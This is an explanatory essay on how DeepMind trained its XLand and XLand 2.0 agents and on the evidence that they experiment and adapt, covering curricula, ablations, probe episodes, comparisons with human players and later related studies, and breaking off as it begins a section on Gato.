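Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little, because it either fails them completely or has already mastered them. Before training on a task, an agent therefore plays ten trial episodes of it, and a control policy that acts at random plays ten more. The task goes into training only if it passes three tests:

$$\Pr[R_\pi > m_s] < m_{\text{solved}}$$

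$$\Pr[R_\pi > R_{\text{cont}} + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{cont}}] < m_{\text{cont}}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's return, $R_{\text{cont}}$ is the control's, and the $m$ terms are adjustable thresholds. The first test removes tasks the agent already does well. The second removes tasks on which it does no better than random play, which are probably too hard for it. The third removes tasks on which random play scores well enough.

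Under one set of thresholds that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent would train on a task only if it beat random play by more than 2 points in all ten trials and never scored above 450. It would train on a task where it scored between 20 and 60 in every trial and random play scored 0, but not on one where it always scored 0 or usually scored 600. The thresholds were looser at the start of training, when the agent had to beat random play by more than 7.5 points in at least one trial and score no more than 375 in at least one trial.

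Under either set, the agent never trains on a task it fails every time, so it has to learn to score on harder tasks by practising easier ones. This curriculum follows the agent's current ability, unlike Procgen's accidental one.

The researchers had already filtered the pool before these tests. To make varied landscapes, they trained a separate agent to find a yellow object, repeatedly made small changes to the worlds, and kept a changed world if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 episodes but fewer than half. They also searched for games that ranged from fully cooperative to fully competitive, because random combinations of statements almost never produced a fully competitive one.

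The mix of tasks changed as the agents improved. From the third generation onwards, opponents became stronger, games became more competitive, goals had fewer options, and more statements had to change before the agent could get any reward. These trends came from applying the three tests to improving agents rather than from explicit programming.

### A population tuned together, and five generations

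The right thresholds are hard to guess and probably change during training. DeepMind therefore adjusted them with population-based training, as it had for DMLab-30, and gave each agent its own thresholds and learning rate. After the first 500 million steps, the system compared the agents every 100 million steps on validation tasks that none of them had trained on. An agent that did clearly worse than another received a copy of the better agent's weights and settings. The system then changed some of the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 1.2. This spread the thresholds that produced good all-round agents through the population.

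Training ran for five generations of agents. Agents in each new generation started with fresh weights and, for their first 4 billion steps, also trained to imitate the best agent of the previous generation. They imitated it only at steps that followed an unrewarded one, so it helped them find a reward without constraining what they did once they had it. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of opponents and partners for later generations. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that each generation started with new networks because neural networks seem to lose some of their ability to learn after long training.

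Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. That is about 845 years of simulated play, which takes about 46 days at the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second. Each agent averaged roughly 65 episodes per task, a tiny fraction of the practice that a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels got on each level.

### Rewarding the agent for undoing its work

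The first two generations trained on a different reward, called self reward-play. It pays the agent for satisfying its goal, then for making the goal false again, then for satisfying it again, and so on until the episode ends. If $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$, the new one is

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

Whenever this reward arrives, the discount factor drops to zero for that step, so the agent aims only to reach the next change as quickly as possible. If the goal is to be near a yellow sphere, an agent that gets there at step 100 and stays until the end earns 801 points under the ordinary reward but only 1 under self reward-play. It has to walk away and come back to earn more under self reward-play.

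The ordinary reward can discourage an inexperienced agent from touching anything, because the agent can't see its reward and moving an object might break a state that is already earning it. Self reward-play removes this risk by rewarding the agent whenever its goal becomes satisfied or stops being satisfied. This greatly increased the share of tasks on which agents earned any reward. But self reward-play doesn't teach an agent to keep its goal satisfied, so the last three generations went back to the ordinary reward.

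Self reward-play also weakens the case that variety alone taught these agents to experiment. For two generations, training directly rewarded agents for changing their simulated world, and later agents started by imitating the ones this produced.

### Scores on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. None of the worlds or games appeared in training, and the researchers excluded from training any game that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects. The test games used the same relations, objects and floors as the training games, so a high score shows that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar elements.

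Some goals allow far higher returns than others, so Stooke and colleagues scaled the scores. They first took the agent's average return on a goal when paired with the least favourable co-players and co-player goals:

$$\text{perf}(\pi \mid \mathbf{g}) = \min_{(\pi_j, \mathbf{g}_j)} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[R_\pi]$$

The researchers averaged the agent's score over worlds $\mathbf{w}$, then divided it by the best score that any mixture of reference agents achieved on the same goal. If the agent averages 300 and the best mixture 400, the normalised score is 75%. If the agent averages 450, it is 112.5%.

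The researchers reported percentiles because an average can hide failures. An agent that scored 150% on six games in ten and 0% on the rest would average 90%, but its 10th-percentile score would be 0%. The researchers also measured participation, the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward.

| Measure | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
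| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

By the end of the second generation, self reward-play had produced agents that could score at least briefly in almost every game. Later generations improved mostly by learning to collect much more reward. The 10th percentile of scores rose most, so the agents also improved on the games where they had been weakest.

The final agent scored on every task in the test set except the 5% that a human could not have solved either. Most of those required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one was impossible because of a physics bug. Participation is easy to achieve, because it takes only one rewarded step, about an eighth of a second. The 10th-percentile score is more impressive, since it means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on nine games in ten.

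The reference scores came from agents DeepMind had trained earlier in the project, some on simpler versions of the tasks. The median of 112% therefore means the final agent usually beat those earlier agents. It doesn't measure how close the agent came to perfect play or to a skilled person's play.

A harder test used 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including capture the flag, hide and seek, and puzzles in which the agent must use objects as tools. Many of these are tasks the generator would rarely or never produce. The final agent averaged 585 of a possible 900 points, at least 65% of the best achievable score. It earned no points on six of the tasks, so its complete success on solvable tasks applies only to the generated test set.

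Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the agent was following the goal it was given, which the CoinRun agents did not need to do. In 500 simple tasks, they replaced the goal partway through the episode, which never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well on the new goal as a copy whose memory they had cleared when the goal changed. If it had kept pursuing the first goal, it would have scored lower. The test covered only the simplest cases, because the other players stood still and each goal was a single statement.

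### Thirty minutes of further training

The researchers then fine-tuned the final agent separately on some of the hand-written tasks, for 100 million steps (about 30 minutes) each. They compared it with the same agent before fine-tuning and with a new agent trained from scratch on the task for the same number of steps. The percentages are shares of 900 points, which is more than even a perfect player could earn on most tasks because reaching the goal takes time.

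| Agent | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Zero-shot | 39% |
| Fine-tuned | 77% |

The agent trained from scratch earned no reward on most tasks. The pretrained agent improved on every task, including one of the six on which it had scored zero. In that task, another player follows the agent around, and the agent must lead it to a particular floor.

Scores improved by an average of 340% across tasks, although the average score only doubled. The two figures probably differ because percentage gains are very large on tasks where the agent started near zero. If one score rises from 10 to 80 and another from 600 to 700, the average gain is 358%, while the total rises by only 28%.

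Fine-tuning worked well partly because the agent could already see, move and handle objects. It had also had 2,000 times as much experience as the agent trained from scratch, so broad training would save experience overall only if the same agent went on to learn many new tasks. The researchers didn't compare it with an agent pretrained for just as long on a narrower range of tasks, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from breadth.

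A reader who had worked on smaller randomised simulations objected to the cost of that pretraining in a comment beneath *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*. The reader argued that more realistic worlds would be extremely expensive to build, that agents would exploit flaws in the simulated physics, and that learning everything about the world from scratch wastes data. The reader suggested starting from a pretrained model and stating the goals in ordinary language.

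### What each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the training process to measure what each contributed. They first tested agents trained from scratch for 16 billion steps, as in the early generations. With all the early training aids, agents scored on 84% of tasks. This share fell significantly as the researchers removed task selection, the special discounting in self reward-play, and self reward-play itself. An agent with none of these aids learned no useful behaviour.

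They then repeated the exercise with the third generation's setup and measured the 10th-percentile score. These agents trained on the ordinary reward for 20 billion steps, and for the first 4 billion they imitated an agent that had trained with self reward-play.

| Change to the full method | Approximate loss in score |
|---|---:|
| Population-based training removed | 20% |
| Goal-attentive network also replaced with a simpler one | a further 30% |
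| Only task selection removed | 65% |

Removing task selection reduced performance more than removing the other two parts together, even though these agents had a capable agent to imitate at the start. Training in generations also helped. When the researchers kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, the fifth overtook it after the same amount of additional training.

The agents trained without task selection drew from the same enormous space of tasks as the others, but the tasks they drew were often too hard or too easy to learn from. Variety alone was therefore not enough in XLand, and much of the agents' performance depended on how their tasks were chosen. DeepMind kept a curriculum as one of three main components when it trained the Adaptive Agent in a later version of XLand, as described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

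The ablations (tests that removed parts of the method) don't show how much breadth contributed once the tasks were well chosen. The 2021 experiments did not include the comparison needed to measure this, which would train agents with the same selection process and number of steps on fewer games, for instance 7,000 instead of 700,000. With so few games, the selection process might run out of tasks of the right difficulty, or the agents might memorise the games.

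## XLand: the evidence for experimentation and persistence

High scores on new tasks don't show how an agent earned them. DeepMind's July 2021 announcement also credited the XLand agents with "general, heuristic behaviours such as experimentation". The economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated part of the announcement in *A Step Closer to General AI* (2021). In the paper, Stooke and colleagues list trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use, switching between options and cooperation. Their evidence for the first three is mainly three episodes, each on a task they built by hand to see what the agent would do.

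### Three cubes

In the episode behind the experimentation claim, the agent is in a big open room with only three cubes in reach. Its goal is

$$\text{near}(\text{black}, \text{purple}) \wedge \text{near}(\text{yellow}, \text{purple}) \wedge \neg\,\text{near}(\text{black}, \text{yellow})$$

A line with the purple cube in the middle works if the outer cubes are each within a metre of it and more than a metre from each other. A person could work this out before touching anything. The three relations can be true or false in eight combinations, and only one earns the reward, but far less than an eighth of the possible cube positions produce that combination. Stooke and colleagues therefore call the puzzle a very hard exploration problem.

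The agent began by bringing the cubes together. About 10 seconds in, with the yellow and black cubes too close to each other, it looked over the scene and moved the cubes again. It repeated this several times over the next few dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it reached an arrangement that met the goal, looked at it, and stopped moving the cubes.

Experimentation is largely a matter of acting, looking at the result and acting again, but this puzzle had no hidden rule to discover. The agent received its goal as an input, and "near" meant the same thing as in every training episode. The XLand agent used trial and error on a problem that it could in principle have solved by reasoning, whereas the slot-machine players could learn the payouts only by pulling levers.

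Stooke and colleagues cautiously suggest that the shuffling "could be a general heuristic fallback behaviour" for tasks that the agent can't solve through understanding, and they describe the agent as stumbling upon the solution. They don't list the arrangements it tried, so it is unclear whether it avoided ones that had already failed. An agent that moved the cubes at random and stopped as soon as the goal was met would have looked much the same. Even that agent would have learned something useful, because stopping at the right moment is harder than moving objects at random.

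### A ramp from a thrown slab

In the second episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, and no ramp led there. XLand's generator never produced such a world in training, because it always connected the floors players needed to reach.

The agent first moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a ramp, then started throwing objects about. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent used its freezing gadget to hold it there, which works for only five seconds. A moment later, with the slab and the pyramid both in view, the agent went up the slab to the pyramid.

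Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp underneath them, or because it had learned to stir up its surroundings whenever it had no better idea. Under either explanation, it did not plan to build a ramp. But it did respond well when a slab happened to land as one, since freezing the slab at that moment is useful only if the agent is about to climb it.

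DeepMind published clips of the same agents reaching the pyramid with objects in several different ways, and commented that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but still occur consistently. It gave no success rate. However, the paper's list of hand-written tasks includes Tool Use Climb 1, in which the agent must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. The agent never earned any reward on that task. It may be a different level from the one in the clips, but Stooke and colleagues don't explain how the two results fit together.

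### A yellow sphere comes into view

In the third episode, the agent had a goal with three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor but no sphere, and its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

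The agent clearly used new information here, but it did not have to experiment to get it. The designers also built the goal-attentive network to make this kind of switch. The estimate for the whole goal should be at least as high as the estimate for each option, and this was true about 90% of the time across many episodes with more than one option.

### Signals inside the network

The value estimates in these episodes are predictions of future reward, made by a part of the network that never receives the reward as input. In the ramp episode, the estimate rose sharply once the frozen slab and the pyramid were both in view, before the agent had earned any reward. This is good evidence that the network represented the slab as a way up.

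The agent stopped shuffling the cubes, but Stooke and colleagues note that even when the cubes met the goal, it was "clearly not content". Its value estimate and internal activity didn't look like those of an agent that had succeeded. DeepMind's announcement leaves this out and describes agents that stop "when they recognise the correct state has been found".

To look for such recognition across many tasks, the researchers recorded the network's activity at 180,000 moments of play. They then fitted a Kohonen network, which arranges patterns of activity on a flat map so that similar patterns land close together. The map had 900 points. For each point, they calculated how often a property was true of the moments that landed there, for example that the agent was holding an object. Finally, they measured how well the point alone predicted the property, using balanced accuracy:

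$$\text{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right)$$

Among the moments that have the property, $TP$ counts the correct predictions and $FN$ the wrong ones. $TN$ and $FP$ do the same for the moments without it. Always guessing "no" scores 50%, however rare the property is. The researchers treated a property as present in the network's activity if the score reached 80%.

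The agent's network passed the test for representing whether the agent was in a rewarding state. It also passed a stricter version that required it to be right about every relation in the option earning the reward. None of the three parts of the network examined passed when the test covered every relation in the whole goal, including the options the agent wasn't pursuing. The agent seems to keep track of what matters to its current option and little else.

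The agent can therefore usually tell when it is earning a reward, though its designers trained this skill directly. It is uncertain whether the agent uses the signal to decide when to stop, because Stooke and colleagues did not alter the signal to see the effect, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze network.

### Where the agents got nowhere

These are the six hand-written tasks on which the agent earned nothing.

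| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it could see but could not go straight to |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows it to a particular floor |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller, higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |

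Half of these tasks depend on influencing another player. In Make Follow Easy, the other player's goal is to be near the agent, so the agent only has to go to the right floor and the other player will follow. But the agent can't see the other player's goal. Stooke and colleagues say it could succeed only by experimenting with the other player's behaviour, for instance by walking off to see whether the other player follows, and that their agent does not do this.

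That makes it a better test of experimentation than the cubes, because the agent had to act to uncover the fact that mattered. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, the agents do not seem to experiment with other players' behaviour. They do seek out other players to see what they are doing, but apparently do not provoke responses to learn more.

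Fine-tuning on Make Follow Easy fixed the failure, but it probably did not teach the agent to test other players in general. The other player always follows in that task, so the weights can store that fact and the agent does not need to test for it.

The gap tasks showed a different weakness. The agent had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. XLand's training worlds contain no places that a player can enter and never leave, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they can't get trapped. Trial and error works well when an agent can undo its mistakes, as it always could in training. The agents did earn some reward on a version with a smaller gap.

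They also failed on tasks that needed several ramps to climb several floors. If a ramp usually starts with a lucky throw, each extra ramp needs another, so success becomes less likely. An agent that understood what a ramp was for could build a second one much as it built the first.

### How general the behaviour is

A general behaviour should appear on held-out tasks, and the probe tasks meet this requirement. The ramp task is the most convincing case because the training worlds could not have included its problem. However, all of the probes took place in XLand.

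Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and edited the Alignment Newsletter, gave the personal view that readers would make too much of the result. Shah thought the agents had learned "general strategies for solving a specific class of games in XLand", not general strategies for solving problems. Shah's rule of thumb is that an agent copes with changes in a feature only if that feature varied during training. Shah predicted that the agents would fail in any environment that didn't look very similar to XLand, and at goals the training language could not express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other.

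The chasm fits this rule, since the risk of getting trapped never varied in training. The ramp is harder to explain, since access to higher floors never varied either. But Shah called the rule a first-order effect rather than a law, and the agents had presumably thrown and frozen many objects before. The XLand probes don't settle the larger disagreement, because none of them tested the agents in another environment.

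The cube episode is only weak evidence that the behaviour depends on what the agent knows. One of the hand-written tasks, Stay Where You Spawn, could have provided a check. It rewards the agent for staying where it starts, so an agent that disturbs things out of habit should do badly. But the paper reports only that the agent earned some reward, which it would have done on its first step even if it then moved away.

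Stooke and colleagues measured conflict avoidance much more thoroughly than experimentation. They saved 13 copies of the agent at different points in the last generation's training and had every pair play 1,000 episodes of a game. One player could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other earned reward when the yellow sphere was on a grey floor. More heavily trained agents were more likely to choose the purple sphere and so avoid a conflict, even though this did not on average raise their scores. The researchers could have measured experimentation in the same way, for instance by counting how often each copy went back to an arrangement of cubes that had already failed.

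### Variety, or a reward for changing things

Stooke and colleagues call the shuffling "a potential consequence of an open-ended learning process", but without comparing few games with many, they can't show that variety caused it. Others saw this gap, and *Proposal*, a forum post prompted by XLand, called for experiments on how generalization in reinforcement learning depends on the complexity of the problem. It noted that the result had set off discussion of how soon advanced AI would arrive, and that some people had drawn parallels to the GPT language models.

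The shuffling could instead be a habit that training rewarded directly in early agents and that later agents copied. Self reward-play rewarded the first two generations for changing things. Later generations imitated their predecessors only when they were earning no reward, and the cube agent earned none for about 50 seconds.

This is an inference from the training method, and Stooke and colleagues did not test it. A reasonable argument against it is that imitation took up only the first 2% of the final agents' training, which left them plenty of time to lose a habit that didn't increase their reward. Perhaps self reward-play started the habit and the variety of tasks kept it useful.

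### Persistence

The paper does not measure persistence or claim that the agents have it. The closest evidence is the cube episode, where the agent kept trying for about 40 seconds after its first arrangement failed. It changed the arrangement each time but used the same method throughout.

XLand agents also had nothing to gain by giving up, because they received no reward while their goal was unmet and no penalty for moving. Training put little weight on distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 7.5 steps per second, a reward 10 seconds away counted for 47% of its value, and one 50 seconds away for only 2%. The 40 seconds of shuffling are therefore easier to explain as a series of short attempts, each of which might soon have earned a reward, than as one sustained effort.

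In another probe, the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope, tried to block it with its body as it came down, and often ended up pinning it against a wall. In King of the Hill, where a player earns reward for being alone at the top, the best fourth-generation agent sometimes got stuck in a loop on the way up, and the fifth-generation agent reached the top more reliably. Better navigation and greater persistence would explain that improvement equally well.

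The most direct check is a task in which the agent can see its target but cannot approach it directly, so it has to give up the obvious route and find another. The researchers wrote two such tasks. The agent earned some reward when the target was a floor and none when it was a cube. The researchers do not explain the difference.

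## XLand 2.0: the Adaptive Agent that learns hidden rules by trial

The physics in the 2021 version of XLand never changed, so its agents had few facts to discover by experiment. In January 2023, DeepMind presented XLand 2.0, where some rules change from task to task and are often hidden from the agent. DeepMind trained the Adaptive Agent there, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports the most direct test of experimentation in this line of work.

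### Rules the agent has to find out

Each rule in XLand 2.0 has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the listed objects appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the objects that disappear. Under one rule, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come within a metre of each other, a purple cube and a black cube replace them. Other conditions involve touching, holding or seeing.

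The goals are simpler than in 2021, usually something like "hold a black cube", and most of the difficulty lies in the rules. The task generator picks a goal, then builds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to get the objects the goal requires. It also adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects without producing anything helpful. Then it hides some of the information, so the player may know only that a rule exists, or may see the rule with an object or the relation blanked out.

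Dead ends make indiscriminate trial and error risky in XLand 2.0. The 2021 agents could shuffle cubes or throw slabs around without harming their chances, but an agent that touches every object to every other in XLand 2.0 will soon destroy something it needs.

Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The task then resets to the same starting state, apart from the direction the agent faces. During training, the agent gets one to six trials at a task and keeps its memory between them. Unlike the 2021 agents, it receives its latest reward as an input, and it can see how many trials remain. As with the slot machines, the weights can store only a way of finding the answer.

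### Memory, choice of tasks and a teacher

The Adaptive Agent's memory is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which applies attention to stored records of earlier steps. It covers about 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play, just enough for six trials of the longest tasks. A recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, but adding attention to it made up most of the difference in performance.

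Choosing tasks at random again worked badly, so the researchers tried two kinds of automatic selection. One extended the 2021 filter, replacing its random control policy with one that does nothing. The other trained only on an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the most left to learn, as measured by the error in the agent's predictions of future reward during the last trial. Errors in earlier trials are a poor guide because an agent still working out the rules is bound to make them. Both methods did much better than random choice, and the archive did best, especially when the agent had many trials.

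The final agent also spent its first 4 billion steps imitating a smaller teacher agent. This helped large networks most. A network with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but clearly better when both had a teacher.

DeepMind trained the teacher from scratch on the ordinary reward, without self reward-play, so the Adaptive Agent's habit of trying combinations can't have come from a reward for changing things.

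The main single-player agent had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of simulated play. Its training took four weeks, after one week of training the teacher.

### One task, trial by trial

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world contains none. Two hidden rules decide what happens when objects touch. Call the three objects involved A, B and C:

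$$\text{touch}(A, B) \rightarrow \text{black cube}$$

$$\text{touch}(C, B) \rightarrow \text{nothing}$$

An agent that puts C against B loses both, and without B it can't make the cube until the next trial. The terrain blocks much of the view and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* follows the agent through three trials of 20 seconds each.

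| Trial | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | The agent reached the dead end | 0 |
| 2 | It combined the right pair and held the black cube | 13 |
| 3 | It did the same more efficiently | 16 |

After the first trial, the agent has enough information in memory to rule out combining C with B. The two pairs left are A with B, which makes the cube, and A with C, which does nothing but use up time.

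These three trials alone are weak evidence that the agent used this information, because an agent with no memory that kept trying pairs at random would hit the right one before the wrong one half the time. The averages over 50 repetitions of each test are stronger evidence. The average score in the last trial rose with the number of trials, whereas a memoryless agent's average would stay flat because every trial starts from the same state. With eight trials, the average came close to the score of an agent trained further on the hand-written tasks.

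DeepMind also built four tasks, named Same Signature, that look identical at the start, with the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules. In one, two objects of matching colour make the goal object. In another, the agent must trigger three rules in order. In a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the fourth, the agent must destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, or both will vanish once there is a clear line of sight between them. No fixed routine works for all four, so a player has to act and watch the result.

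### How much it improves

The researchers divided each score on the 1,000 generated test tasks by the best score of a copy of the agent fine-tuned on those tasks, so a score of 1 roughly matches an agent that already knows the task.

| Measure | One trial | Last of 13 trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The agent's weakest results improved most, although it had never trained with more than six trials. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after 13, while agents trained with up to 24 trials and a memory four times as long kept improving for over half an hour. Extending the memory without adding training trials made no difference.

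Some of this improvement comes from remembering the layout rather than learning rules. The terrain and objects are the same in every trial, so an agent that only remembered where things were would also score higher each time, and the headline figures don't separate the two effects.

The agent doesn't seem to sacrifice early reward to gather information. It scored the same in the first trial whether it had one trial or eight, although it could see how many remained. It also did as well on a single trial as an agent trained only on single trials. The researchers suggest that pursuing reward from the start may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training discouraged anything else. The discount factor of 0.99 gives some support to the second explanation, because a reward one trial later counts for only about 22% of its value with 20-second trials and 5% with 40-second trials. The agent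 mostly experiments by trying combinations that might work and learning from the ones that fail.

A separate test shows that whether the Adaptive Agent experiments depends on what it already knows. The researchers let a fine-tuned agent control the Adaptive Agent's body for the first trial while the Adaptive Agent's own memory recorded what happened. In Same Signature, a colour-matching task, the Adaptive Agent normally tries out different objects, but after the demonstration it triggered the correct rule immediately and got a perfect score. When the solution needed three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. This is better evidence of experimentation than the 2021 cube episode, because the same agent faced the same task with and without the missing information.

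### Against human players

DeepMind recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written tasks after 23 practice tasks. Because players would remember a task they had already seen, each person got only one session per task, with a set number of trials between one and eight. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both the human players and the agent improved with more trials. To compare how fast they improved, the researchers rescaled each group's scores by its own lowest and highest, and on this scale the agent's curve was above the human one. Rescaling removes any difference in how well the two groups played, so the claim that the agent adapts as quickly as humans is about the rate of improvement. The researchers rescaled partly because some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. But the human players also saw a much sharper picture, at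 800 by 600 pixels compared with the agent's 96 by 72.

People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. In Spacer Tool, two objects must come together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand, and the agent failed even after watching a human expert do it. It also failed after demonstrations of a task in which it had to turn a fragile object into a safe one, carry it and turn it back. The agent did solve a task that people didn't, probably because the task demands very precise control. It had many small objects on a high plateau, and all the rules were displayed.

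The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a failure in a simple task with no tools or hidden rules. The path forks, with a yellow cube on the right and a black cube on the left. When the goal was the yellow cube, the agent tended to go left for several trials in a row and earn nothing, even though it had the results of earlier trials in its memory. The researchers suspect that it learned a preference for black cubes or for going left during training. One demonstration was enough to correct the behaviour.

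### Bigger networks, longer memories, more tasks

Across networks with 6 million to 265 million transformer weights, larger ones scored higher after the same number of training steps. The gains were biggest when the agent had many trials, so size helped adaptation more than first attempts. Because larger networks needed more computation per step, the smallest could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion when total computation was held equal, and a network with about 57 million weights did best. Longer memories helped even when a shorter memory could already hold a whole set of trials, and they still helped with total computation held equal.

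The comparison between the pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks is the important one for breadth. The table shows what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

| Setting | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Transformer weights | 23 or 75 million | Same |
| Memory | 1,800 steps | Same |
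| Choice of tasks | Filter | Same |
| Teacher | One trained on the smaller pool | Same |
| Training | 25 billion steps | Same |

Training on the larger pool gave higher test scores, most clearly at the 20th percentile and for the larger network, which suggests that larger networks overfit a small pool more easily. Each setting had only one training run, though five runs of a similar agent differed little.

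The pool sizes exaggerate the difference in what the agents experienced. Each task that passes the filter gets at least 30 trials, or 2,250 steps for the shortest tasks, so 25 billion steps can cover at most about 11 million tasks. That is less than 6% of even the smaller pool, so neither agent would have repeated a task very often. But the agent trained on the smaller pool saw the same world about 12 times as often and the same game 10 times as often. The benefit of the larger pool therefore came from its more varied worlds and games, and the number of possible combinations matters little.

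Another experiment tested the effect of terrain by training agents on the same number of games in either 4,000 worlds or one empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects. In the empty room, networks above 42 million weights did worse, while in the varied worlds performance kept rising with network size up to at least 75 million weights. But the two sets of agents had different teachers and different tests, so terrain may not explain the whole difference.

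### What others have found since

DeepMind's training was too expensive for most laboratories to repeat. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea in *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open-source grid world with millions of ready-made tasks. It runs at millions of steps per second, and its tasks were hard for their baseline agents.

Learning from recordings takes less compute. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, used 50,000 GPU hours to record agents learning nearly 30,000 of these grid tasks, 100 billion steps in all. A network that learns to continue such records might improve at new tasks as the recorded agents did. The standard methods struggled on new and varied tasks, so tens of thousands of tasks were not enough to produce general adaptation with this approach.

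*Vintix* (2025) reports a similar limit with far fewer tasks. Its model trained on 87 control tasks and improved by trial and error on some of them, but it couldn't yet handle significantly new ones. It reached 47% of expert performance at opening an unfamiliar door lock, which was one of its successes.

The amount of training variety an agent needs depends on how many ways its environments can differ. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) found that performance in two small navigation worlds improved rapidly up to 25 training configurations, and that adding more improved it by less than 3%. By then the training data covered every way in which those worlds could differ. XLand 2.0 has at least $10^{40}$ possible tasks, so performance there would probably level off only after training on far more of them.

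*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies learning over repeated trials to language models. It trains them on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests them on others, such as Mastermind and maze navigation. The test games differ more from the training games than in DeepMind's tests, where new tasks always had familiar controls and kinds of objects.

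The most controlled study of task variety since then found mixed results. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world where objects combine according to recipes the agent can't see. Researchers can vary the layouts, the objects and the shape of the recipes separately. When agents moved to a new set of tasks, those with more varied earlier training started closer to their previous success rate.

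The agents then trained on ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes per set, the success rate at the end of each set climbed from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it reached 79% by the third set and only 81% by the tenth. Yet these agents kept improving on the first set without practising it, from 77% to 93%. Seth and colleagues think training kept refining what all the sets share and neglected what was particular to each new one. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continued learning didn't remove the plateau. The same plateau also appeared in the simulated physics puzzles of *Kinetix* (2024).

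These agents adapted by changing their weights, whereas the Adaptive Agent's weights stay fixed while it plays. Banyan's rules for combining objects are also the same in every task, so an agent can learn them once and needs to experiment less. Banyan's results therefore don't contradict DeepMind's finding that a larger pool of tasks improves adaptation from memory, but they show that variety can make later training less effective.

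## Gato: one network trained to imitate experts on 604 tasks

The agents trained on DMLab-30, Procgen and XLand all learned from reward. In May 2022, between its two XLand papers, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned without reward, by behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce recorded actions. Most of the recordings came from agents that had mastered their tasks through reinforcement learning. Although people have often cited Gato's results alongside XLand, they are evidence about how broad data affects imitation learning, not about reinforcement learning on many environments.

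### One stream of tokens

Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. It predicts the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Its developers converted every kind of data into these items, called tokens. Text uses 32,000 numbers, one for each word fragment, and a button press is already a whole number. They split the range of a continuous quantity, such as a robot joint command scaled to lie between −1 and 1, into 1,024 equal bins, whose tokens start at 32,000. A command of 0.5 falls in bin 768, so its token is 32,768. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and each square takes one place in the sequence.

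A recorded game then becomes one long line of picture, action, picture, action. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

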